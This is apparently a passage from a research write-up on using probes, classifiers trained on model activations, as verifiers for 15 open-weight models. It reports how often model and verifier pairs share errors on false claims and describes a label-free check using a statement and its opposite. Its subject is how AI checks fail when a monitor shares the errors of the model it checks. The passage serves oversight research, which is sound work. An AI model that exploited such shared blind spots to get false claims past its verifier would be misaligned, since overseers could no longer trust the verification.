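In experiments with 15 open-weight models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, researchers compared the models' answers with those of *probes*, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The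 share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A team choosing a verifier should therefore measure joint errors on its own labelled cases instead of relying on the models having different makers.

Without labels, a team can still prove that some shared errors exist by giving both models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. On three of the datasets, among the pairs of opposites where two models accepted the same statement, the models shared an error in 8% to 37% of pairs, depending on the dataset, and this check could prove it in 2% to 11%. The check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.
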